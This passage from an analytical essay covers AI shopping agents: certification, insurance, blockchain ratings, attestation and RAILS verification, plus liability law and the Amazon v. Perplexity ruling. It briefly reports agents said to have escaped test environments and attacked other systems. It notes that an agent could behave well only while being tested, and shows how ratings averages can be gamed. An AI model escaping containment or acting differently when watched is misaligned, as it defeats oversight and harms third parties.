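Sellers can handle some of these problems without a guarantee. A hotel can charge a deposit for each reservation, and a shop can stop its negotiating agent from going below a minimum price. These external limits work against any agent, but they do little about lies, collusion or leaked prices, so the case for behavioral guarantees is strongest there.

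### How silence could become a bad sign

Guarantees could become normal even if no seller required them. If a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it, but can't lie about it, a skeptical buyer takes silence as bad news, so the seller ends up disclosing. Two economists published versions of this argument in 1981, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

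With shopping agents, the buyer's side knows how honest the agent is, and the shop does not. Suppose agents' honesty scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each operator can prove its agent's score for free. For each point of honesty a shop believes an agent has, it offers terms worth ten cents more per order.

At first, the shop treats a silent agent as average, with a score of 50. Every operator with a higher score gains by proving it. Once they have all done so, the silent agents average only 25, so operators with scores between 25 and 50 now gain by proving theirs too. This continues until only the worst agents are silent.

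The argument weakens when proof costs money. Let *c* be the cost of proof in dollars per order, and suppose that only operators with scores above *s* pay for it. The silent agents then average *s*/2. An operator with a score of exactly *s* does equally well either way when

*0.10s − c = 0.10(s/2), so s = 20c.*

If proof costs $2 an order, operators with scores below 40 don't provide it, and the shop treats them all as if they scored 20. If it costs $5 or more, nobody pays for it, so the shop can't infer anything about an operator's score from the lack of proof.

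Some operators may also be unable to get proof. Suppose proof is free, but only one operator in ten can get it, regardless of honesty. Most agents that offer no proof would then have operators who couldn't get it, so the average for this group would fall only from 50 to about 49. If nine in ten operators could get proof, the average would fall to about 24.

Large operators would probably be the first to come under pressure to get certified. If an audit cost $100,000 a year, it would add a tenth of a cent per order for an operator with 100 million orders a year and $100 per order for one with a thousand. A shop could therefore reasonably be suspicious if a large operator had no certificate, but not if a small one had none.

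All this assumes that the proof is reliable and covers the conduct the seller cares about. The table lists the main candidates, including ERC-8004, a draft standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, and RAILS, a system for deciding whether an agent has done its job before payment is made.

| Means | What it verifies | Who vouches | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
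| Operator vetting | Who runs the agent, and perhaps how | A network or marketplace | In use |
| Certification | Test results and the operator's procedures | A certifier and its auditors | In use |
| Insurance | That someone will pay for covered losses | An insurer | In use, but new |
| ERC-8004 ratings | What other accounts say about the agent | Almost anyone with a blockchain account | In use |
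| Hardware attestation | Which software is running | The chip's maker | An existing technology that ERC-8004 and RAILS would apply to agents |
| RAILS | Whether good enough evidence supports the agent's claim | Several verifiers | Partly deployed |

### Vetting and certification

Vetting by a card network costs each seller little and can keep out fraudsters, but a respectable company can still run an agent that misbehaves. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped controlled test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction, though the attacks caused no reported damage. All three companies would presumably pass a check on who runs the agent.

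Certification involves testing the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a certificate called AIUC-1 in 2025, with more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and effects on society. AIUC runs the technical tests, and outside firms such as Schellman collect the audit evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the operator's policies and controls. According to LRQA, another assurance firm, early adopters of AIUC-1 include the software companies UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs.

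The tests put an agent through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. If an agent passed 5,000 tests without a failure, and the tests were independent and typical of its real work, we could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below about 0.06 percent. That would still allow up to about 600 failures in a million purchases. The tests may also not be typical, and a flexible maximizer that recognized a test would have a strong reason to behave well during it.

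The security executive Lenny Zeltser raises other problems in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides what the certificate covers. It also picks its own auditor, and auditors want repeat business. AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that companies can get once certified. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That gives them a real incentive to be strict, but only about harm that leads to claims.

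The larger problem for a shop is the certificate's scope. LRQA's examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), prompt injections and hallucinations, which mostly matter to the firm that deploys the agent. An agent could avoid all of these and still lie to the shop about having a rival offer.

### Insurance

An insurer promises to pay if something goes wrong, so it doesn't have to prove that an agent is honest. ElevenLabs bought the first policy that depends on AIUC-1 certification. The policy covers what the company's voice agents do for the customers who deploy them. Rune Kvist, an AIUC founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates "financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often require particular precautions.

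In principle, insurance premiums could be lower for bounded agents. Suppose misconduct costs $200 on average and happens in one of every 1,000 orders by a maximizer but one of every 10,000 by a bounded agent. Expected claims are 20 cents per order for the maximizer and 2 cents for the bounded agent. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge the maximizer's operator far more.

Insurers can't do this reliably yet. Claims Journal reports that they have little history of claims involving AI and find the risk hard to price. They also worry that a single model could cause losses at many companies at once. Some may decline to treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a cyber loss. That description arguably covers an agent that is built to maximize an objective and lies because lying helps it do so.

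Coverage is also uneven. Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions, but Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, describes exclusions spreading in standard business policies. Cowbell's new policy is meant to fill that gap for small and medium-sized firms. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI coverage while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

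The startup Harbor plans to go further by monitoring a company's agents, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The monitoring might help sellers more than the insurance. A policy helps a seller only if it covers harm to outsiders and the seller can show that the harm happened, which a seller who never discovers an agent's lie can't do.

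### Public ratings

Sellers could instead rely on what others say about an agent. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries, for agents' identities, feedback on them and independent checks of their work. In the original draft, agents rated the agents they hired, which helps buyers more than sellers. The version now running lets any account except those of the agent's owner or operators rate an agent, so a shop could rate a buyer's agent too.

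*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* studied about 173,000 ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026, along with x402 payments. Only 3 to 15 percent of agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. At least 98.7 percent of the feedback came without evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the permitted scores are almost unlimited. An attacker who wants to move an average from *m* to *τ* when there are already *n* ratings needs just one new rating:

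*v = (n + 1)τ − nm.*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 doesn't solve the problem. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 85, five new ratings of 100 raise the average to 90. On Base, a rating typically costs about a quarter of a cent, so those five would cost less than two cents. The typical agent needs only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

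Review manipulation appears to be common. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* traced who first put money in each reviewer's account and flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers as members of coordinated groups. Removing the flagged reviews left 87 percent of rated agents on Base with no feedback.

The standard warns against trusting unfiltered averages and leaves it to others to build better scores. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the total trust that honest agents extend to a group of accounts, so that an operator gains nothing by adding fake accounts to the group. Requiring proof of payment with each review would also help, although an operator could still pay itself.

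Even honest ratings can mislead, because an ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token and an operator could sell an agent's good record to someone with a worse agent. An agent with a bad record can also register again under a new identity.

The registry for independent checks might be more useful to sellers, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks by May. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left the registry out because it held too little to study.

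### Proof of which program is running

A certificate is useless if the operator swaps in a different agent after the tests. Hardware attestation can help detect this. A protected part of a processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. If the hash matches the one in the certificate, the seller knows the certified software is running on that processor.

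The hash doesn't show that the software behaves well unless someone has tested that exact version, and every update changes the hash. The same model may also be honest under one operator's prompt and deceptive under another's. An attestation that also covers the prompt would be stronger, but it would still leave out whatever the agent reads during the task.

Attestation requires the operator to run the agent on suitable hardware, and the seller to wait for the signature and trust the chip's maker. Attestation is most useful together with certification, but the two cover only what the certified program does. The operator could still use a second, unattested program to open false accounts.

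### Releasing money according to the evidence

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) argue in *RAILS* that existing payment systems show whether an agent had permission and whether the money moved, but not whether the agent did what its principal wanted. The RAILS system checks the result of each job instead of the agent's general character. Both authors work for Evolutionairy AI, which is developing the system.

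Before the work starts, the parties sign a description of the job, including any forbidden acts and the weakest kind of evidence they will accept. RAILS ranks evidence as follows, from weakest to strongest:

1. The agent's own report
2. A report that the agent has signed
3. A statement signed by an outside witness, or a receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result (neither ranks above the other)
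4. A hardware attestation
5. A mathematical proof

Several verifiers, which may be programs, language models or people, then judge the work and declare which evidence they used. RAILS gives each verifier's vote the weight

*weight = reliability × 1 if all its evidence meets the minimum, or × 0 if any doesn't.*

Suppose the parties require at least an outside receipt to show that Anna's boots arrived. A verifier that relies on the agent's word gets no vote, even if its reliability is 0.9, while one that relies on the delivery company's receipt and has a reliability of 0.6 gets a vote with a weight of 0.6. The weighted majority decides, and the payment is provisional until the appeal period ends.

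de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested this on 180 invented cases, in which nine language models judged whether agents had completed their work. When faulty work had only the agent's own report behind it, the models approved between zero and 96.7 percent of it. RAILS approved none.

That result follows almost automatically from the rule, since RAILS doesn't count such reports, true or false. In 30 pairs of cases with identical wording, where one report was true and the other false, no model approved the true one more often. The drawback is that honest agents without better evidence don't get paid either. In a separate simulation, a fixed requirement for attestation let nothing through, while accepting weaker evidence for small jobs let 40.7 percent through.

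RAILS could forbid an agent to lie to sellers, but someone would still need evidence that it hadn't lied. A delivery receipt can show that boots arrived, but no similar record shows that an agent was honest. A signed transcript would help if someone could check the claims in it. Otherwise, a strict minimum for evidence would delay payment for honest and dishonest agents alike.

The evidence a verifier needs may not exist on the seller's side. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated assessment of 330 merchants with online stores that could determine the full price from the published terms at only 18.

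Verifiers can fail too. In Virtuals, evaluator agents decide when to release money from escrow, and Mao and colleagues point out that compromising an evaluator is therefore a new way to attack a deal. Verification also costs money, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan concede that a $5 job doesn't justify six verifiers. They describe the scoring and the decisions as deployed, but the deposits and penalties exist only in the specification.

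### Who asks for such guarantees today

The clearest demand for certificates comes from firms choosing an agent to use, rather than from shops selling to agents. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting companies display AIUC-1 certification in its public registry, which it presented as help for businesses choosing a provider. Zeltser says the best reason for a company to get certified is that its customers ask for it.

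AP2 and x402 don't require any guarantee of behavior, and Visa hasn't disclosed its detailed criteria for vetting agents. Mastercard comes closer with its rules of conduct for agents that receive Agentic Tokens, but those rules mainly protect the consumer and the bank. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are still discussing a shared framework that would cover behavior.

The case for behavioral guarantees therefore rests on reasons sellers might want them, without an example of a merchant, marketplace or payment network refusing agents that can't show they deal honestly. A large marketplace seems the most likely to start requiring guarantees, because it sees many orders from each operator and can compare sellers' complaints. But it may not need an outside certificate, since it could keep its own records and suspend operators whose agents cause trouble. That would reward good conduct wherever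 the marketplace can see it, whether the agent is bounded or is a maximizer that behaves well because it expects misconduct to be caught.

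## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

How strongly anyone demands mandates depends on who pays when Anna's agent orders the wrong boots. Who pays varies with her card, her country and sometimes her choice of agent.

### A shop that pays for disputes

Suppose a shop makes $20 on each $200 order. When a customer wins a dispute, the shop refunds the $200, doesn't recover the goods, and spends $25 on fees and staff time. Each lost dispute leaves the shop $225 worse off than a good order. Suppose also that 2 percent of agents' orders end this way, and that a mandate would cut that to 0.5 percent.

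*expected profit = $20 − (dispute rate × $225)*

The shop expects $15.50 from an order without a mandate and $18.88 from an order with one.

Now suppose the shop must choose one rule for all agents. It can ask none of them for a mandate, or it can refuse every agent that lacks one and lose a share *x* of its agent orders. The strict rule pays only when

*(1 − x) × $18.88 > $15.50,*

which means *x* has to be below about 18 percent. If one agent order in five would go elsewhere, the shop is better off not asking.

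Few shops have to make that choice, because the same checkout can read a mandate when there is one and handle other orders the ordinary way. Refusing an order earns the shop nothing, so it should refuse agents without mandates only when their dispute rate exceeds 20 ÷ 225, or about 8.9 percent. Below that rate, it does better to take both kinds of order and favor agents with mandates, for example with a discount of up to $3.38.

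A shop with thinner margins would be stricter. If it earned only $5 on the same order, it would refuse agents without mandates once the dispute rate reached 2.2 percent.

The 8.9 percent figure also leaves out the card networks' monitoring of merchants. According to PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* (2026), Visa lowered its threshold for merchants' fraud and disputes from 2.2 percent to 1.5 percent on April 1. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that a merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its payment processor.

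Suppose a shop's human customers dispute 0.5 percent of orders. If the dispute rate on agents' orders were 2 percent, the shop would exceed Visa's threshold only once agents placed two-thirds of all orders. If the rate were 8.9 percent, it would exceed the threshold once agents placed about 12 percent of orders. A shop with a lot of agent traffic might therefore get strict with agents well before their individual orders became unprofitable.

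### When the bank pays instead

If the issuer has to absorb the $225, the shop makes $20 whether or not the customer complains. The shop therefore gains nothing from a mandate, and it loses a sale if it refuses an agent.

The issuer's position is very different because it earns much less from the order. If its fee is $3, the same formula gives these results:

| Who pays for disputes | Earnings on a good order | Expected result without a mandate | Expected result with a mandate | Refuse agents without mandates above |
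|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | $20 | $15.50 | $18.88 | 8.9% |
| Issuer | $3 | −$1.50 | $1.88 | 1.3% |

At a dispute rate of 2 percent, the bank that issued the card loses money on the average agent order without a mandate. It would be better off requiring mandates than accepting all such orders, even if the requirement drove away every agent. Moving the loss from shops to banks therefore makes a demand for mandates more likely, although the demand would come from banks rather than shops. A bank might still hesitate, because a customer whose agent it turns away can pay with another bank's card. To enforce the requirement, the bank also has to recognize when an agent is paying.

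If Anna bears the loss, as she does with irrevocable stablecoin payments, neither the shop nor the bank gains much by asking for a mandate.

The assumed fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent could happen because a mandate prevents wrong orders or because it helps the shop win disputes about them. The shop saves the same amount either way, but in the second case Anna still has the wrong boots and no refund.

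### What the card networks' rules say

Visa now has rules specifically for agents' purchases. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates them to April 18, 2026. They apply to "agentic payment providers", such as the company behind Anna's agent.

According to Goodwin, a provider must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* adds that the purchase must use the payment token set up for the agent. These duties cover much of what a mandate does and go further than the optional Trusted Agent Protocol. But they fall on the provider, so they give a shop no reason to refuse an order. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home presumably has no provider to register.

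*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, quotes Visa's rules as making the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Under this clause, if Anna's agent buys the wrong boots, she can't dispute the charge as unauthorized, just as she couldn't if she had ordered them herself. She could still dispute it if the boots never came, and Visa's rules can't override her statutory rights.

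Visa tries to stop some errors before payment. Its service for agents compares each request for a token with the instructions the user authenticated, then compares the merchant's charge with that request. These checks should catch a charge above Anna's limit, but probably not the wrong pair at a permitted price.

Mastercard's rules are less explicit. FBT Gibbons found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public rules for processing transactions. Those rules divide online payments into ones the cardholder starts and ones the merchant starts later, such as a monthly subscription. An agent's purchase fits neither category well. If Anna counts as having started it, her bank may ask for authentication that only she can complete. If the shop counts as having started it, the rules require an earlier authenticated payment to the same shop, but the agent may have only just found that shop.

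In its general rulebook of June 2, however, Mastercard (2026) requires wallet operators that join Agent Pay to follow that program's standards. It also makes each operator responsible to Mastercard and its member banks for "all acts or omissions" arising from the performance of its wallets. A bank could use that broad wording to argue that the operator of a misbehaving agent is responsible, though Mastercard doesn't mention wrong purchases.

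American Express has committed to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. American Express issues many of its own cards, so this resembles the case in which the bank pays. The promise covers only registered agents, as the model would predict, so it gives cardholders a reason to choose one, which a rule aimed at shops would not.

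It is still unclear how disputes over agents' purchases will work. TinyFish found no dispute code for agents' purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no place in a dispute file for the contents of a mandate. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing dispute rules for agents, and that banks expect calls from customers who say their agent misunderstood them. Until those rules exist, a shop can't count on a mandate to win a dispute.

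### American law on payments

In the United States, Anna's rights depend on how her agent pays.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E limit a consumer's losses from unauthorized debit card transfers. But Goodwin explains that if she gave her agent the card details, the law presumes she authorized its payments, even those outside her instructions. She can protect herself from later payments by telling the bank she has withdrawn permission.

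FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The consumer probably can't call the purchase unauthorized, so she pays. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) reads the law similarly and warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The association represents banks, which would otherwise be the obvious place to ask for a refund. It points out that card networks promise more protection than federal law requires, but their zero-liability promise also covers only *unauthorized* transactions.

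The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z apply to credit card payments. A payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If Anna simply dislikes the boots, she has an incentive to claim they aren't what she agreed to buy.

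Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss from such disputes in practice. So an American shop that takes credit cards is the closest real case to the first row of the table, and it has a moderate interest in mandates. Large merchants may be able to pass the loss to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs firms' bank payments and all wire transfers. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorized it.

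Suppose Acme and its bank agree that any payment order from Acme's agent needs a valid mandate. Acme will usually bear the loss from a bad order if the bank checks the mandate properly, but the bank loses that protection if it skips the check. The law therefore gives the bank a direct reason to insist on a mandate, provided the two sides have agreed to use one.

### Whether the agent made a contract

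Payment law doesn't settle whether Anna agreed to buy the boots. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew its terms.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly stops courts from rejecting a contract only because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Under UETA, a seller can prove attribution in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure works. A mandate Anna signed for the Tarn or the Fell would be good evidence that an order for the Tarn was hers.

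UETA also lets an individual undo certain mistakes she makes when dealing with the other side's program, such as ordering 11 pairs instead of one, if the program gave her no chance to correct them. This right doesn't clearly extend to mistakes made by her own agent.

Anna might instead try to recover the money from the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers this the main unresolved risk, because the payment statutes don't address it and courts would have to look at what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

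Its example is a flight that meets every instruction but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs, recheck her bags and catch a connection. She could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A mandate would not settle that argument, because it would prove only that the price and dates were right, which nobody disputes.

### European law

The European Union's main law on this question is the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, which EU lawmakers have been working to replace. Under PSD2, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way she and her bank agreed on. If she denies that she consented, the bank must show that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove that she consented. She normally bears at most €50 of an unauthorized payment unless she committed fraud or was grossly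 negligent.

PSD2 has no special category for an agent that had permission and used it badly. If Anna's open mandate counts as consent to the payment, the protection for unauthorized payments doesn't help her. If she approved a card payment without knowing the exact amount, a separate rule may let her ask for a refund within eight weeks when the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. That rule doesn't help if her only complaint is that the agent bought the wrong color.

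PSD2 also requires *strong customer authentication* for many online payments, which means at least two independent checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the authentication must be tied to a specific amount and payee. Anna can't easily authenticate a payment on Monday if her agent won't choose the shop until Wednesday. Visa's live European purchases avoid this problem only because the cardholder is there to approve each one with a passkey.

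For many wrong purchases, ordinary consumer law matters more. EU consumers can generally return goods they bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay return postage. Anna could send the boots back. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for fixed dates or concert tickets, where an agent's mistake is likely to cost more.

### How chip cards and 3-D Secure spread

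Card networks have spread security measures before by changing who pays for fraud. Until October 2015, the American bank that issued a card generally absorbed the loss when someone used a counterfeit of it in a shop. The major networks then moved that loss to whichever side hadn't adopted chip technology. If a thief copied a chip card's magnetic stripe and used the copy at a shop without a chip terminal, the shop's side paid. The bank still paid if the shop had a terminal but the bank's card had no chip.

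Most American shops bought chip card terminals, though they didn't have to. Visa counted 392,000 merchant locations accepting chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.7 million, or roughly 80 percent of storefronts, in 2019.

Fraud also moved to remote payments, where chips didn't help. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

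Online, the equivalent measure was 3-D Secure. A merchant that uses it to authenticate a cardholder can generally pass the loss from a fraudulent payment to the issuer. Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson argued in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010) that the early version was badly designed but had spread to hundreds of millions of accounts because it gave banks and merchants an incentive to adopt it. They also worried that banks would use it to push losses onto customers. A signed mandate could likewise leave Anna with the loss.

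Merchants adopted authentication more slowly where it lost them sales. Many American shops avoided 3-D Secure because customers gave up at the extra step. A shop that would lose a share *x* of its orders to a strict mandate rule faces the same trade-off. European shops had much less choice because the law required strong authentication.

A network could copy the chip rule for mandates. If a shop's checkout couldn't read them, the shop would pay for disputed agent orders. If the checkout could read them but the agent had none, the issuer would pay. Shops would then have a strong reason to support mandates but little reason to require them. Roughly the same thing happened with chips, when shops with new terminals kept swiping cards that had only a stripe. Issuers would be the ones to put pressure on agents without mandates, and in the example they start refusing them at a dispute rate of 1.3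 percent.

Mastercard already has a stricter rule of this kind for phone wallets. If a wallet operator lets users verify themselves with a method Mastercard hasn't approved, the operator is fully liable for issuers' resulting fraud losses. A similar rule for agents could make their providers pay for purchases made without a valid mandate. Shops wouldn't need to change anything, and providers would have an immediate reason to require mandates from their users.

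### Evidence without a liability rule

No such rule comes with AP2, which aims only to provide evidence that "helps payment networks establish accountability and liability principles".

Supporters sometimes make liability sound more settled than it is. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025), PayPal's announcement of its support for AP2, promises consumers "confidence that liability never shifts unfairly". It ties accountability to real-world parties such as the user, the merchant or the issuer, rather than to the agent. It doesn't list the company that runs the agent, which may be best placed to prevent the error.

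Under Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 program, better evidence already changes who pays. Merchants can use the program to show that a cardholder took part in an online purchase that she now calls fraudulent. Since October 2025, Visa has automatically qualified American transactions for it through Visa Secure, its version of 3-D Secure, and it introduced a fee for successful cases in April 2026. The program could be a model for mandates, but it is designed for the complaint "I never ordered this", and a customer whose agent ordered the wrong pair may admit that the agent was hers.

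The Legal Context Protocol addresses a different gap, the terms of a purchase. Suppose the boots are the right pair at the right price, but the sale is final and Anna expected to be able to return them. None of AP2's ten constraints covers a shop's return policy. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes the new open standard, which records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent agreed to. The protocol also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

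PYMNTS gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. She has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. A record of the terms could show whether the agent accepted a nonrefundable fare, but she and the travel company could still disagree about whether it had permission to.

The record might help the merchant more than the shopper. PYMNTS reports that retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. If a court accepted that position, proof that the agent agreed to a final sale would count against Anna. The pause for approval helps her more, because she can still turn down the terms.

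## How merchants treat AI agents today

An agent can't show a merchant its mandate if the merchant's website won't serve it a page. In a benchmark from October 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues measured how often websites refuse. They sent two programs to the websites of 555 merchants that two large payment processors publicly name as clients. One program only fetched pages. The other was a *headless browser*, which loads pages as an ordinary browser does but without a visible window. Both identified themselves and the company behind the test in every request, and neither tried to get past a barrier.

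Both programs could read the home page at 391 sites, or about 70 percent. Neither could read it at 105 sites, or 18.9 percent. The share that neither could read varied by sector, from 8 percent of sports and venue sites to 29 percent of retailers and 43 percent of travel sites, though there were only 35 travel sites.

Some pages were unreadable because the server never answered, and a few sites disallowed the visit in *robots.txt*, a file that lists the pages automated visitors shouldn't request. If we count only challenges, blocks and error messages as refusals, 76 sites refused both programs and another 43 refused one of them.

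Many of these merchants may never have decided to refuse shopping agents. At 91 of the 119 sites that refused a program, the response revealed a bot-management service, and 61 of those sites used the same one. Twenty-five sites served the plain program but refused the browser, and ten did the opposite, which would be odd as a deliberate policy on agents. At twelve sites, neither program could read the home page, although the site had published a file meant to help language models use it.

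Four large merchants were examined more closely: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware. The airline, resort and hotel blocked both programs from their offer pages. All three sites opened when an AI assistant used a person's own browser, with the person present to approve each step. The browser identified itself as usual, so nothing in the request showed that an agent was using it.

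An agent that announces itself may therefore now fare worse than one that doesn't. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues don't claim that announcing caused the refusals, because they never sent the same program without its name, and the browser sessions differed in other ways. Their programs also carried no signature, so a shop that refused them might admit an agent registered under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. A better test would send the same program to each shop three times, first without a name, then with a name, and finally with a name and a registered signature. Comparing each visit with the next would separate the effect of announcing from the effect of registration.

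The four assessments are a very small sample, with one visit to each merchant. The AI assistant that judged the results had also helped write the scoring rules. The researchers all work for Evolutionairy AI, which develops RAILS and has a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

### Checking a budget in advance

An agent that gets into a merchant's site may still be unable to tell whether an order fits its principal's limits. The resort listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge, but its page didn't mention tax, so the agent couldn't work out the total. It could still reject the offer because the cancellation rule was clear and didn't meet the buyer's terms. The airline promised on one page that customers could cancel within 24 hours without penalty, but said on another that part of the fare was nonrefundable.

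de Valois-Franklin and colleagues also examined 330 merchants with online stores, nearly all of them retailers. The test purchase was one item, delivered to Manhattan within ten days and returnable within 14, for at most the displayed price plus 25 percent. Software applied fixed rules to decide whether the shop's published pages settled each term.

The full price was clear at 18 stores. At another 178, it was still unknown after the software had read the pages, because of tax at 137 stores and shipping at 41. The software did not determine whether the price was clear at the remaining 134.

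These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. The rules excluded any tax rate that the shop hadn't published, but Manhattan's sales tax is a little under 9 percent, well within the 25 percent margin, so an agent that knew the rate could have resolved some of those cases. An AI model also rechecked 192 of the software's verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, and agreed with only 62 percent of them. Most of the errors made stores look vaguer than they were.

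A tight budget is harder to check in advance. If Anna's limit is $150 and the page shows boots for $139 without listing a delivery charge, her agent may have to go to the checkout to find out whether they fit the budget. AP2's checks also take place at the checkout, on a total the shop has signed, so an unclear product page wastes the agent's time but doesn't let it overspend.

None of the four merchants showed a signed offer before checkout. Until then, the only record of what the shop had displayed was the agent's own, which a shop would have little reason to trust in a dispute.

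### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The legal fight over agents in customers' own browsers has centered on Perplexity, an AI search company. Its Comet browser has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains how the browser and Assistant work. Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers.

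Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that it wouldn't authorize Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give Comet's Assistant a *user-agent string* (the line in a request that describes the browser) that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its AI browser, Comet, as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product.

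On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court thought Amazon would probably win because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

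On August 4, the appeals court threw out the order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They treated the Assistant as a tool. Because Comet sent every request to Amazon from the customer's own machine, they reasoned that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers and Perplexity was only helping. The California claim failed for the same reason.

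The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for using an AI-assisted browser. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price for a customer, but the judges found this harm weak and abstract. They weren't convinced by Amazon's security concerns either.

The ruling assessed Amazon's chances at an early stage and didn't decide the whole case. The result might be different for a more independent agent, or for one whose developer's servers contacted the shop directly. The judges left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier dispute in which LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the same hacking law but later won on its user agreement. That case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

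Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) says in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies on contract law.

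A mandate would have done little to help Perplexity in this dispute. Amazon objected to the Assistant using its site without Amazon's permission, and proof of the customer's permission doesn't answer that objection. Amazon didn't deny that customers had asked the Assistant to shop for them.

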